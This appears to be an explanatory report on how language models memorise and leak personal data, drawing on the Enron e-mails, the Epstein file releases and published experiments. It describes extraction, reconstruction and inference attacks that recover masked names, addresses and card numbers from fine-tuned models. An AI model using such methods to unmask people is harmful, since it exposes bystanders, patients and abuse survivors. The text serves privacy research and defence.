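In April 2013 the company BeyondRecognition reported finding more than 7,500 unmasked social security numbers, card numbers, birth dates, home addresses and telephone numbers in an EDRM version of the e-mail collection. According to a summary on ComplexDiscovery, an industry news site, they belonged to spouses, children and contractors as well as employees. Lawyers had been using the collection for years to test e-mail search software.

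The following month, EDRM (2013) and the software firm Nuix removed more than 10,000 risky items from the data and republished it. Sixty items contained credit card numbers, and some of these were contact lists with hundreds of cards each. Another 572 contained social security or other national identity numbers, with thousands of numbers in total. The removed items also included 292 with birth dates and 532 with very personal matters such as illness or legal trouble. Some employees had e-mailed such files to their private addresses, so the data had left the company before any regulator asked for it.

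Even then the cleaning was incomplete. A rival firm, ZyLAB, searched the data again later that year and described further documents with social security and card numbers, according to AIIM's *Protecting privacy essential to protect your organization* (2013). Both firms sell such searches, so they had a reason to advertise what they found. In a more recent review, Intellekt removed 95 messages and 698 attachments that contained government identity numbers. This does not prove that the 2013 searches missed them, because Intellekt could not establish whether its source had been cleaned.

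EDRM has withdrawn its two uncleaned versions, as EnronData's *EDRM Enron Email Dataset* explains. The official download page had been offline since at least August 2013, according to MuckRock's *Terabytes of Enron data have quietly gone missing*. Neither change affected the copies people had already made.

### What Enron can and cannot stand for

Developers have used the Enron mail to build programs that sort messages, summarise them and detect fraud. Quartz's *The emails that brought down Enron still shape our daily lives* reports that Google used it to train a prototype of Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that suggests how to finish a sentence, but not the final product. The mail is also part of the Pile, a large public training set that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020 and used for its GPT-J and Pythia models. Enron makes up well under 1% of the Pile, but a model trained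 on the Pile can contain details from these mailboxes even if its developers never set out to train on e-mail.

Some findings from Enron should hold for e-mail generally. Messages still have headers, signatures and quoted replies, and much of the personal data in them still concerns bystanders. Di Cursi and colleagues found that Enron employees' contacts partly followed a pattern known from other social networks, with a few close contacts and larger circles of less frequent ones. The risk that people can be recognised by their pattern of contacts is therefore unlikely to be unique to Enron.

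The amount and kind of sensitive content are harder to generalise. The mailboxes belonged mostly to senior managers of one energy company, who wrote in English, and most of the mail dates from 2000 and 2001, when the firm was heading for collapse. Probably few of them expected strangers to read it. MIT Technology Review describes how people in finance later learned to keep delicate matters out of e-mail and adopted the abbreviation LTOL, "let's take this offline". Nuix's chief executive said in 2013 that all of the dozens of corporate customers it had checked had badly stored personal data, which suggests that Enron was not unusual then. This is weak evidence about a hospital's e-mail in 2026 and even weaker evidence about a family's.

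The Enron e-mails are also an awkward test of leakage because they have been public for more than twenty years. A model may have been pretrained on them before a researcher fine-tunes it on the same messages, which would not be the case with a private company's mail.

### The Epstein releases

Jeffrey Epstein, an American financier, died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial on sex trafficking charges. On 12 November 2025, the House Oversight Committee released 20,000 pages from his estate (*Oversight Committee Releases Additional Epstein Estate Documents*, 2025). A week later, a new law required the Department of Justice to publish its own files while protecting the victims' identities. The department's largest release, on 30 January 2026, held about three million pages and 1.1 million e-mails, according to *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026).

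The correspondence has become machine-learning data. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, *epstein-data*, by the user kabasshouse, lets people load the documents into a program and select the e-mails by date. The page of *Epstein-Emails*, by the user sleeping-ai, has a section for models trained or fine-tuned on the dataset, so at least one developer has probably trained a model on it. This is not evidence that any large AI company has done so. Di Cursi and colleagues used another structured copy, with 1.1 million distinct e-mails, to study contact patterns. The Epstein e-mails do little to make up for the narrowness of the Enron e-mails, because they centre on one man. He sent about 22 messages a day, while the Enron employees averaged about one.

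Nguyen and colleagues describe a different use, in which the New York Times connected a language model to a searchable database of the files without training the model on them. More than 100 journalists asked it questions. In one case, the program tried to identify the author of an anonymous document by finding similar writing where the name was still visible. The example shows that people already try this on real archives, but not how often it works.

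The department's masking failed in several ways, some of them because the same text was released in more than one copy. OPB's *Powerful people, random redactions* (2026) found many copies of the same e-mail threads, some with different parts masked. *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files* (Sisak, Neumeister and Marcelo, 2026) reported names that were hidden in one version of a file and visible in another. Some masked text also remained readable, a flaw The Washington Times (2025) had reported in a court filing from an earlier release. One e-mail showed a complete credit card number with its security code.

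Searching for a list of full names also proved too narrow. The department told judges that victims and their lawyers had supplied nicknames, e-mail addresses and family names for further searches (Michigan Public, 2026). But the reviewers also hid harmless details, such as what appeared to be a dog's name and the word "Joseph" in a description of a Nativity scene (Newsday, 2026).

The deputy attorney general put the errors at 0.001% of the material, which would be about 30 of the three million pages. A day later the department said it had withdrawn several thousand documents and media files. Lawyers for the victims said that thousands of redaction failures had affected nearly 100 people. In November 2026 the Republican-led House Oversight Committee also criticized the release (Associated Press, *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records*, 2026).

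Six months after the January release, DW's *Epstein files* (2026) reported that dozens of files still contained names, faces or e-mail addresses of survivors, witnesses, informants and others. The department had masked a survivor's name throughout one transcript except on the last page, where a lawyer thanked her. DW also compared the official site with an outside archive and found that more than 500,000 files had disappeared from the site within about two weeks of the release but remained in the archive.

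## How a language model memorises and reveals names

A model trained on the Epstein files could still produce details from them after the Justice Department had withdrawn the originals, even though it would keep no separate copy of each document. A model leaks a name when training has made that name likely enough to appear in its output.

### The probability of a sentence

The probability that a language model gives to a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

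Pr(w₁, …, wₙ) = Pr(w₁) × Pr(w₂ | w₁) × … × Pr(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

These products soon become tiny, so it is easier to count in bits. A word with probability p costs −log₂ p bits, and the bits of all the words add up to the cost of the sentence. Perplexity is the average cost per word, turned back into a number of choices:

perplexity = 2^(total bits ÷ number of words)

A perplexity of 16 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely words at each step. Developers measure perplexity on text the model has not seen, and a lower figure means a better model. Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the arithmetic is the same.

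Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on thousands of judgments that contain the sentence "The applicant, [name], was born in [year]". The table gives invented, rounded figures for the bits needed to encode the version about Ilse Tarrowby. The second column is for a model fine-tuned only on judgments about other people, and the third is for one whose training collection also repeats Ilse's sentence many times.

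| Part of the sentence | Before fine-tuning | Other people's judgments | Ilse's sentence repeated as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| Ilse Tarrowby | 32 | 24 | 5 |
| was born in | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1983 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 64 | 32 | 8 |
| Perplexity over eight words | 256 | 16 | 2 |

The fixed words are the same in every judgment, so each judgment adjusts the model in the same direction, and the model comes to predict those words with near certainty. The name is different each time. The model learns from other people's judgments that a name comes next, which makes every name a little more likely, but it doesn't learn which name. Of the 32 bits that remain, 30 are in the two gaps.

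Repeating Ilse's sentence raises the probability of her name from one in 17 million to one in 32, which lowers its surprisal from 24 bits to 5. If the model continues "The applicant" by drawing words at random according to their probabilities, her name will appear in about one continuation in 32. If it always picks the most likely word, her name may never appear, because another first name may still be more likely.

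### Why names have to be memorised

A model can predict "was born in" from a pattern that many judgments share, but no such pattern predicts the name "Ilse Tarrowby". In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this difference with invented job applications. Each applicant had a reference number calculated from other details in the file, and the models learned to produce it. When the rule for calculating the number was easy, the models worked it out within a few passes through the data and memorised almost none of the numbers. When the rule was too hard to find, they associated each number with the applicant's name instead.

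Developers usually stop training when the model no longer improves on unseen text. Stopping then removed much of the memorisation in the experiments, but it protected names and contact details least. Developers measure improvement as an average over all the words, so training continues while ordinary prose is getting easier to predict, and each further pass shows the model the same names again. In a collection of student essays, memorisation of personal details rose from the start of training. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found more memorisation with smaller collections and with larger adjustments at each training step. All else being equal, a hospital that fine-tunes a model on a few hundred notes therefore puts each patient at more risk than one that uses many thousands.

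### Extraction, reconstruction and inference

*Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) defines three tests of leakage that differ in what the attacker knows. In all three, the attacker can query the model and see its next-word probabilities, but cannot look inside it.

| Test | What the attacker has from the training text | A question about the nurse |
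|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Nothing | Does Ilse Tarrowby's name turn up in text that the model writes freely? |
| Reconstruction | A passage with the name masked | Who is the night nurse whom the hospital dismissed on 14 June 2024? |
| Inference | The masked passage and a list of candidates that includes the right one | Which of the dialysis unit's eight night nurses is she? |

For reconstruction, Lukas and colleagues had the model propose names for the gap. Their program inserted each name and chose the one that gave the whole passage the lowest perplexity, so the words after the gap counted as well as those before it. For inference, the program chose from the names on the list in the same way.

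Success rates can differ widely between attacks on the same model. For one model fine-tuned on Strasbourg judgments, extraction recovered 23% of the personal details and reconstruction recovered 18% of the masked names, but inference identified the right candidate out of 100 in 70% of cases.

Inference is easier than reconstruction because the attacker already has a list of names that includes the right one, so a slight preference in the model is enough. If the model gives Ilse's name a probability of one in a million and each of the other seven nurses' names one in ten million, the attacker will pick Ilse, even though the model would hardly ever produce her name when writing freely. Reconstruction can fail in the same situation because the model has to propose the right name itself. On the Enron e-mails, the program chose correctly about 70% of the time when the right name was among the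 model's proposals, but the proposals often didn't include it.

Extraction can also succeed where reconstruction fails. A model trained on the hospital's e-mail might often produce Odo Pennimarsh's name because it appears in so many signatures, yet fail to identify which masked message he wrote. Producing only a name may still do harm. Lukas and colleagues point out that if all the training notes came from cancer patients, a name alone reveals the diagnosis.

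Many papers also use "extraction" when researchers prompt the model with the exact words that preceded the detail in its training data. Under the definitions above, this is a form of reconstruction. Most of the experiments on repetition, model size and prompt length use this method.

### Exposure, and a test on Enron mailboxes

Low perplexity is not proof of memorisation, because a common phrase is likely even in a model that has never seen it. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, therefore compared a secret only with other secrets of the same form. They added a sentence with a random number to the training text, then ranked all the numbers that could have stood there by the probability the trained model gave them. The score is

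exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so the maximum exposure is log₂ of a billion, or 29.9, which occurs when the model ranks the true number first. If the number ranks 1,000th, its exposure is 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9, and if it is halfway down the list, its exposure is 1. Exposure measures how many of the roughly 30 bits needed to identify the number come from the model.

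In one experiment, the number appeared in a single sentence among five megabytes of financial news. The model ranked it first in the list and rated it about 15 times as likely as the runner-up. But the model's most likely first digit was wrong, so a user who accepted the most likely digit each time would have missed the number. A search that compared complete numbers found it. Memorisation began early. In a run on part of the same data, exposure reached 3 after one pass, which puts the number in the top eighth of the list. After three passes, exposure reached 8.

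Carlini and colleagues then tested whether models would reveal secrets that real people had written. They removed attachments, automatic messages, company-wide mail and quoted text from the Enron e-mails. They then trained a separate small model on the e-mails of each of six employees who had sent at least one credit card or social security number. Within hours, their search recovered three of the ten secrets in these mailboxes (two credit card numbers and one social security number).

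This was an early demonstration that a model could leak text from ordinary e-mail, even when no one had planted a secret in the messages. It is weak evidence of how often this would happen today, because the models were an older type that predicted one character at a time, each was trained on only one person's mail, and the researchers knew what form of secret to look for.

In a contrasting case from the same paper, researchers inserted phrases of random words into the e-mail of millions of users on which Google trained Smart Compose. Even a phrase inserted 10,000 times among a billion sequences reached an exposure of only about 10. This put it in the top thousandth of comparable phrases, but it still ranked far too low for the researchers' search to find it. A count of copies is therefore of little use without the size of the collection and the number of training passes through it.

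### How repetition increases the risk

In the fine-tuned models that Lukas and colleagues tested, a name that occurred twice as often in the training text appeared about twice as often in the output. Some details that occurred only once also leaked. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found a much steeper relation, in which a passage that occurred ten times was about 1,000 times as likely to reappear as one that occurred once. They studied arbitrary passages, typically of 100 characters, in models trained from scratch on web pages, while Lukas and colleagues studied personal details in models that already knew English. Nobody has established which of these differences explains the different results.

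Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) controlled the number of copies directly in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They put 800 e-mail addresses and telephone numbers into the fine-tuning data of four models, between 1 and 50 times each, then gave each model the words before each detail and checked whether it produced the detail. With ten copies, Google's Gemma 2 2B produced 88% of the details, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B produced 64%, and Gemma 3 1B produced almost none. With 50 copies, Gemma 3 1B produced 62% and the fourth model produced 46%.

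These groups contained different details, so the researchers also gave Gemma 2 2B the same 50 details at every level of repetition. It produced none of them after one copy, 36% after five, 90% after ten and 98% after fifty. Because the rate rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off, a study that covers only part of this range could find almost any relation between repetition and memorisation. The thirty copies of a signature in a ten-message e-mail thread would be more than enough for two of the four models to memorise it. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use because part of the training consisted of filling in missing private details.

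In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 26,306 German discharge summaries to write patients' follow-up care plans. Patients' and doctors' names appeared in the input text but not in the plans the models were trained to write. In one of these models, the number of times a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often it leaked. Names in the page headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the researchers made the training steps about ten times larger.

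Szep and colleagues suspect that the surrounding text and its usefulness for the task matter more than frequency. This fits with the controlled experiment, which held both roughly constant. Repetition raises the risk for a given name, but a developer cannot rank the names in a hospital's notes by risk from how often each one appears.

Exposure does not solve that problem either. Noor and colleagues used it to predict which details in the training data their models would actually produce, with an AUC of 69%, where guessing gives 50%. Exposure matched extraction much more closely in the 2018 experiments, but those researchers searched systematically for the secret, whereas Noor and colleagues counted only what the model wrote. A high score shows that training on a detail left a trace, but a developer has to try extracting the detail to find out whether someone can.

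### Larger models

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. All were trained on the Pile, a public dataset that includes the Enron emails. The researchers gave each model the start of passages from the Pile and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages reproduced by 19 percentage points.

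Larger models are also better at guessing, so the researchers gave the same passages to models trained on other web pages. One of these models completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a model of similar size trained on the Pile. Most of the Pile model's successes therefore came from memorisation. The sample deliberately included many repeated passages, so 40% is not the share of the Pile that the model had memorised.

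The effect of model size on memorisation depends on the kind of personal detail. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, checked 483 e-mail addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses from the Pile. The smallest model they tested, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.3% of the e-mail addresses, and the largest, with 6.9 billion, reproduced 19.6%. Telephone numbers stayed below 5% at every size, with no clear trend. An e-mail address often resembles its owner's name, which may appear just before it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, attribute much apparent recall to such cues.

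After fine-tuning, a model's size is a less reliable guide to how much it will leak. Lukas and colleagues extracted 9% of the personal details in their court judgments from the smallest model and 23% from a larger one. In the German hospital experiment, however, fine-tuning tended to increase leakage in models with fewer than 4 billion parameters but did not do so consistently in those with 8 to 12 billion. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent effect of size when they stopped training each model at the point where it performed best on unseen text. In some of their runs the largest model memorised least, because they had trained it in smaller steps. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a small model is safe or that a larger one will leak more.

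### Longer prompts

A prompt is the text that a user gives a model to continue. Its length affects how much memorised text the model reproduces, but not what the model has memorised. In the 2022 experiments by Carlini and colleagues, the 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the test passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after a prompt of 450. Fewer passages match a long prompt, so the model is less likely to continue with a different one.

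For the German summaries, the benefit levelled off sooner, with success rising sharply between 25 and 50 tokens and very little after that. Lukas and colleagues found that inference became slightly less accurate in very long passages.

A model is most likely to reveal a memorised name when the prompt is a long, exact passage from the training document. Chatbot users seldom have 50 exact words from such a document, but readers of a masked judgment do. If a court publishes Ilse's judgment without her name and a legal publisher trains a model on the original, a reader could use the published text as a prompt to recover her name. Masking the public copy then protects her less than it would if no such model existed. Developers who test only with short prompts may also find no leak in a model that would output her name after a longer one.

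### How one person's data affects what leaks about another

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, showed that a person's risk also depends on who else is in the training data. In their main experiments, they inserted e-mail addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on the result. They then gave the model 25,000 short pieces of web text to continue and counted the addresses in its output. This was extraction in the strict sense because the prompts were unrelated to the people concerned.

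Researchers tested the effect of adding people by training ten models, the first on a tenth of the addresses and each later one on another tenth, until the last had them all. When the models chose words at random from the most likely candidates, addresses in the first tenth leaked more than seven times as often from the last model as from the first, although each still appeared only once in the training data. The last model revealed 283 addresses in total, compared with 57 for the model trained on half of them. One likely reason is that a model trained on more addresses writes addresses more often, so each memorised one has more chances to appear.

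When the researchers deleted every leaked address from the training data and retrained the model from the same starting point, it stopped revealing those addresses but revealed others that had not leaked before. It took four rounds of deletion and retraining before the same prompts produced no more addresses. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also caused new ones to leak. To check whether randomness in training explained this, the researchers retrained five models without deleting anything, and these revealed fewer new addresses. The newly leaked addresses had already been unusually likely outputs of the original model, but not quite likely enough to appear.

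If Karin Wexcombe withdrew her mail from St Aldwin's training data and the hospital retrained its model, the change could cause the model to start leaking a colleague's address. The colleague would have made no decision and would probably not hear about it.

An address can also begin to leak long after the model was trained on it. Borkar and colleagues saved copies of the model throughout training and found that up to a third of the memorised addresses first leaked from a later copy than expected. Later training text with similar names usually triggered the leak. When the researchers removed that text and repeated the training step, all but 10 of 177 such addresses stopped leaking. A developer who fine-tunes a tested model on new data would therefore have to test it again for leaks of the old data as well. *Sleeping Secrets* similarly distinguishes forgetting from deletion, because information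 that a model no longer produces may still be recoverable.

The study covered only e-mail addresses, whose shared format makes them more likely to affect one another than, say, diagnoses are. It also tested only complete retraining, not the methods that need less computation and are meant to remove particular records from a trained model. The four rounds of deletion ended when one fixed set of prompts extracted no more addresses, but other prompts might have extracted more.

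## Measured leakage in case law, e-mail and health reviews

In 2023, Lukas and colleagues compared leakage across three kinds of text by running the same attacks on models fine-tuned on court cases, company e-mail and reviews of health care providers. Most experiments on memorisation use only one kind of text, so they do not allow this comparison. Later researchers have compared some of these kinds of text on newer models, and their results do not agree on which kind leaks most.

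### The same attacks on three collections

Lukas and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-2 in four sizes, from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned a separate copy on each collection and stopped training when the model no longer improved on unseen text. The court cases came from the European Court of Human Rights, and each record held one numbered fact from a case. The Enron e-mails had no header fields, except where a message included a forwarded one. The Yelp reviews were of places such as dental and psychology practices.

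To measure extraction, the researchers had each model write 15,000 passages of 256 tokens from an empty prompt, or about 4 million tokens per model. Software marked the names in this output and compared them with the names in the training text. Recall is the share of the training names that appeared in the output, and precision is the share of names in the output that came from the training text.

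GPT-2 already knew some names before fine-tuning, such as those of politicians. The researchers therefore had the original model generate about 13 million tokens and ignored every name that appeared in that text. In the reconstruction and inference tests, they left out the gaps that the original model already filled correctly. These exclusions make the results more convincing but also hide some real leaks. For example, the name of a private person who shares it with a film star would not count, even if the model had memorised a judgment about that person.

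### Results without privacy protection

The table shows recall for extraction and the share of correct answers for the other two tests. The reconstruction figures are for people's names.

| Test | GPT-2 model | Court cases | E-mail | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Small | 9.44% | 6.26% | 11.31% |
| Extraction | Medium | 12.97% | 6.56% | 11.23% |
| Extraction | Large | 22.96% | 7.23% | 13.63% |
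| Reconstruction | Small | 2.25% | 6.29% | 0.42% |
| Reconstruction | Medium | 3.36% | 7.26% | 1.31% |
| Reconstruction | Large | 18.27% | 12.68% | 1.69% |
| Reconstruction | XL | 13.11% | 15.25% | 6.40% |
| Inference, 100 candidates | Large | 70.11% | 50.50% | 28.31% |
| Inference, 500 candidates | Large | 51.03% | 34.14% | 15.55% |

No kind of text leaks most in every test. E-mail has the lowest recall in every extraction test but the highest success rate in three of the four reconstruction tests. Reviews leak most in extraction from the smallest model but have the lowest success rate in every reconstruction test. Court cases lead in reconstruction only with GPT-2 Large, which is also the only model that Lukas and colleagues used for inference. Their inference ranking might therefore differ with another model size.

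In the court data, reconstruction rises more than fivefold between the Medium and Large models, then falls with XL. The paper gives one figure per model and no margin of error, so chance may explain part of this. Training stopped when each model's performance levelled off, so the models may also have made different numbers of passes through the data. Apart from the most repeated names, the models mostly leaked different names, so a developer who tests one model learns little about which people another will expose.

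### Shares of names and numbers of names

Recall depends on how many names there are to find. The training e-mails contained 105,880 different names, the court cases 16,133 and the reviews 17,035. If the percentages apply to these counts, GPT-2 Large revealed about 7,700 names from the e-mails, the most of the three despite the lowest recall, compared with about 3,700 from the court cases and 2,300 from the reviews.

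All the models generated the same amount of text, which made it harder for the e-mail model to leak a large share of the names in its data. To match the court model's 23%, it would have had to produce about 24,300 different real names, or one every 158 tokens. The share would matter more to a person in the data, because it is closer to their own chance of exposure, while the number would matter more to an organisation that must notify everyone affected. Neither figure is an exact count of people, because several people can share a first name and one person can appear under several forms of their name.

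Of the names the e-mail model produced, 35% were real, compared with 30% for the court model and 14% for the review model. This precision fell as an attacker collected more text. For the court model, half the names were real after 500,000 tokens, but only 30% were after 4 million.

### The argument from fixed structure

Lukas and colleagues offer a short explanation for the higher inference rates on court cases and e-mail, which they call likely rather than proven. It has four steps:

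1. Judgments and company e-mail have a more fixed structure than reviews.
2. Personal data in them therefore recurs in similar sentences.
3. Training on similar sentences strengthens the model's association between a name and its context.
4. An attacker who has the context can therefore recover the name more often.

They do not state the third step, but the argument needs it. They also did not measure how fixed each collection's structure was. The first step is still easy to accept, because Strasbourg judgments introduce applicants in stock phrases and most Enron messages have a greeting, a body and a footer with contact details, while reviewers write as they like.

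The second step can mean that many people's names appear in the same sentence pattern, or that one person's name appears repeatedly in nearly the same sentence. A pattern such as "The applicant, [name], was born in [year]" teaches the model where a name goes but not which name to use, so it should help extraction more than inference. To choose Ilse Tarrowby's name, the model needs something specific to her, such as the dialysis unit or the date of her dismissal. By contrast, each copy of Odo Pennimarsh's signature puts his name next to the same job title and telephone number, and this repetition could create the association that the third step assumes.

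Fixed wording could also raise leakage because a model that has learned the stock phrases has little left to improve except its predictions of the names. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested a similar situation with invented job applications. In most training examples, the answer was a detail in the file, but in a few it was the applicant's favourite number, which was random and appeared nowhere in the text. The researchers list having a few hard examples among many easy ones as a condition that increases memorisation. Names in formulaic judgments are similarly rare and hard to predict, though nobody has run this test on judgments.

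The evidence is clearer that a text's structure affects which attack works. Lukas and colleagues compared their reconstruction method with an older one that uses only the words before the gap. Using the words on both sides made the attack about three times as successful on court cases and seven to eleven times as successful on e-mail. An e-mail usually names its recipient in the first line, so few words come before the name and most of the clues come after it.

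### Corpus size, repetition and kinds of name

The three collections differ in more than structure. The table describes the training text, with totals calculated from the number and average length of the records.

| | Court cases | E-mail | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 118,161 | 138,919 | 78,794 |
| Average tokens per record | 88 | 346 | 144 |
| Total tokens | 10 million | 48 million | 11 million |
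| Records with a name | 24% | 81% | 55% |
| Average occurrences of each name | 4.66 | 11.68 | 5.35 |
| Average tokens per name | 4.00 | 3.00 | 2.17 |

If repetition alone determined leakage, e-mail would leak the most and reviews slightly more than court cases. Repetition can help explain why e-mail leads most of the reconstruction tests, but not why reconstruction works so much better on court cases than on reviews. If collection size determined leakage, the two smaller collections would leak more, since models tend to memorise more when trained on less text. That fits the extraction results but not the reconstruction results.

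Court cases and reviews are similar in total length, number of names and repetition, so comparing them is close to a controlled experiment. With all four models, reconstruction worked two to eleven times better on court cases. Size and repetition can hardly explain this, so structure is a more plausible cause. But the names also differ. Most names in the judgments are full names such as "Ilse Tarrowby", which belongs to one case. Reviews usually give only a first name, and "Ilse" could fit many of them. If a first name occurs five times, it may refer to five people, and the repetition then does little to connect it with any one context.

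The choice of candidates in the inference test may also have made the court cases easier. The researchers drew the candidates at random from the names in the same collection, and the Strasbourg court hears cases from all over Europe. A model can learn from other judgments that Turkish surnames often appear near Turkish towns. If a masked case comes from Ankara and only five of the 100 candidates have Turkish names, the model can raise its chance of picking the right name from 1% to 20% without having memorized the applicant's name. Leaving out the gaps that the original GPT-2 filled correctly does not remove this effect, because the model may learn the pattern during fine-tuning. Lukas and colleagues do not report how much of the 70% this effect explains.

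### Why reviews cannot stand in for medical records

Lukas and colleagues describe their three domains as case law, health care and e-mail. The health care text consists of Yelp reviews, which customers write for the public in their own words, without the record numbers or lists of diagnoses found in health records. Reviewers usually refer to doctors by surname, while patients mostly appear under a first name, if they are named at all. A surname that leaks from a model trained on these reviews is therefore more likely to be a doctor's than a patient's. The researchers still found sensitive reviews that described a relative's illness in detail, with times and places that could identify the person.

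The 1.69% reconstruction rate therefore can't be used as an estimate for a model trained on hospital notes. Discharge summaries have standard headings and put the patient's details at the top, so they could leak more than reviews if fixed structure does increase leakage. But results for names may not apply to other details, since Szep and colleagues found that fine-tuning on real clinical text sometimes made dates and postal codes harder to extract.

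### Invented people in medical and legal conversations

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, invented people to avoid using names that a model had already learned. They took health and legal questions and answers from Reddit and assigned each exchange to a person with an invented name, birth date, city and e-mail address. A language model then extended the conversations with requests that needed these details, such as requests for a letter to a doctor, a court filing or a list of nearby clinics. Each person appeared in about two or three conversations.

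The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, an open-weight model, on each dataset. Their attacker always knew the person's name and sometimes had a summary of the problem, some demographic facts or the conversation with the personal details masked. The attack searched for complete values, such as whole dates. When guessing cities and birth dates, it gave less weight to answers the model would rank highly for anyone. The table shows how often the attacker's 50 best guesses included the right answer when the attacker knew only the name.

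| Detail | Medical, before fine-tuning | Medical, after | Legal, before fine-tuning | Legal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 11.1% | 15.7% | 30.4% | 36.0% |
| E-mail address | 7.9% | 15.9% | 6.1% | 14.9% |
| Birth date | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

After fine-tuning, the attacker found more than twice as many cities in the legal data as in the medical data. Most of that difference existed before fine-tuning. Furukawa and Oprea explain that the people in the legal data were concentrated in fewer cities, so common ones were easier to guess. They had already excluded New York and Los Angeles, which the original model suggested for nearly everyone. Fine-tuning itself added 5.6 percentage points in the legal data and 4.7 in the medical data. When the attacker also had a summary of the person's problem, fine-tuning added more in the medical data (7.9 points) than in the legal data (4.4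 points).

The success rate for birth dates is close to chance. If birth dates were spread evenly over 80 years, 50 guesses among the 29,200 possible dates would include the right one 0.17% of the time. E-mail addresses are easier to guess because they often contain the person's name, which explains why the original model found some of them. Fine-tuning roughly doubled the success rate in both datasets. When the model was also given the masked conversation, fine-tuning added 11.8 percentage points for medical addresses and 7.8 for legal ones.

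Neither subject leaked more in every test. Both datasets consist of forum questions and answers, followed by exchanges that the same model wrote, so this result would be expected if the form of the text matters more than its subject. But the researchers did not vary the form, so the result only weakly supports the argument about structure.

The choice of model had a clearer effect. When the attacker had a summary of the medical problem and five guesses, fine-tuning raised the success rate for e-mail addresses by 13.8 percentage points in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 4.8 points in the 7-billion one, but lowered it by 0.6 points in the 3-billion one. A DeepSeek model of about 7 billion parameters showed only small gains. The attack also worked on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers could reach only through the company's interface, so keeping a model's parameters secret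 does not prevent this kind of leakage. Knowing only the name, they found 13.2% of the medical e-mail addresses within 50 guesses, compared with 5.5% before fine-tuning.

### E-mail and judgments on newer models

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R.R*, removed the difference in size between e-mail and court cases. They fine-tuned four newer models on 4,000 Strasbourg texts or 4,000 Enron messages, then tried to fill masked gaps in 2,000 texts of each kind. The court texts averaged 88 words and the e-mails 90. Their main attack had the model rewrite the whole masked text many times, collected the values it supplied and chose the most likely one. They also tried asking the model directly for the missing value. The table gives the percentage of gaps filled correctly for all kinds of identifier combined.

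| Model | Asked directly: court cases | Asked directly: e-mail | Main attack: court cases | Main attack: e-mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.07 | 2.55 | 25.68 | 33.31 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.56 | 2.11 | 14.79 | 20.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.24 | 2.09 | 16.35 | 25.38 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 2.11 | 0.62 | 11.10 | 16.71 |

Even when the collections are the same size, which one leaks more depends on the attack. E-mail leaked more on every model with the stronger attack, as it had with three of the four GPT-2 models, but court cases leaked more on every model with the direct question.

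Court cases may be harder because of their mix of identifiers, since judgments often give exact dates, which are hard to recover in full. Meng and colleagues instead suggest that the texts are shorter and that most identifiers occur only once in each. These reasons are unconvincing because the average lengths are almost equal and, as the researchers note, most identifiers in the e-mails also occur only once. The newer models may also have been trained on the Enron mail already, and the researchers did not subtract what the original models could fill in. Their results are a good reason to doubt that judgments generally leak more than e-mail, but they do not establish that judgments leak less.

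The largest comparison measures the copying of whole passages instead of personal details. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned models in a single pass on a million 128-token passages from each of six sources. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly. They left out passages that the original model could already reproduce. The results below are for Pythia, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters.

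| Source | Passages reproduced |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.015% |
| Books | 0.053% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.31% |
| Program code | 2.56% |
| Chatbot conversations | 4.09% |
| Enron e-mail | 4.59% |

The model reproduced about 300 times as many passages from e-mail as from ordinary web pages, although the amount of training was the same. The researchers also used how easily the text could be compressed and how many copies there were to predict, fairly well, which e-mail passages two other models would memorise (an AUC of about 88%). They conclude that duplicated and templated text causes much of the memorisation in e-mail and chats. This is the best available evidence that repetitive text leaks more, but a reproduced passage could be a standard disclaimer with nobody's name in it. The test also included no judgments or clinical notes.

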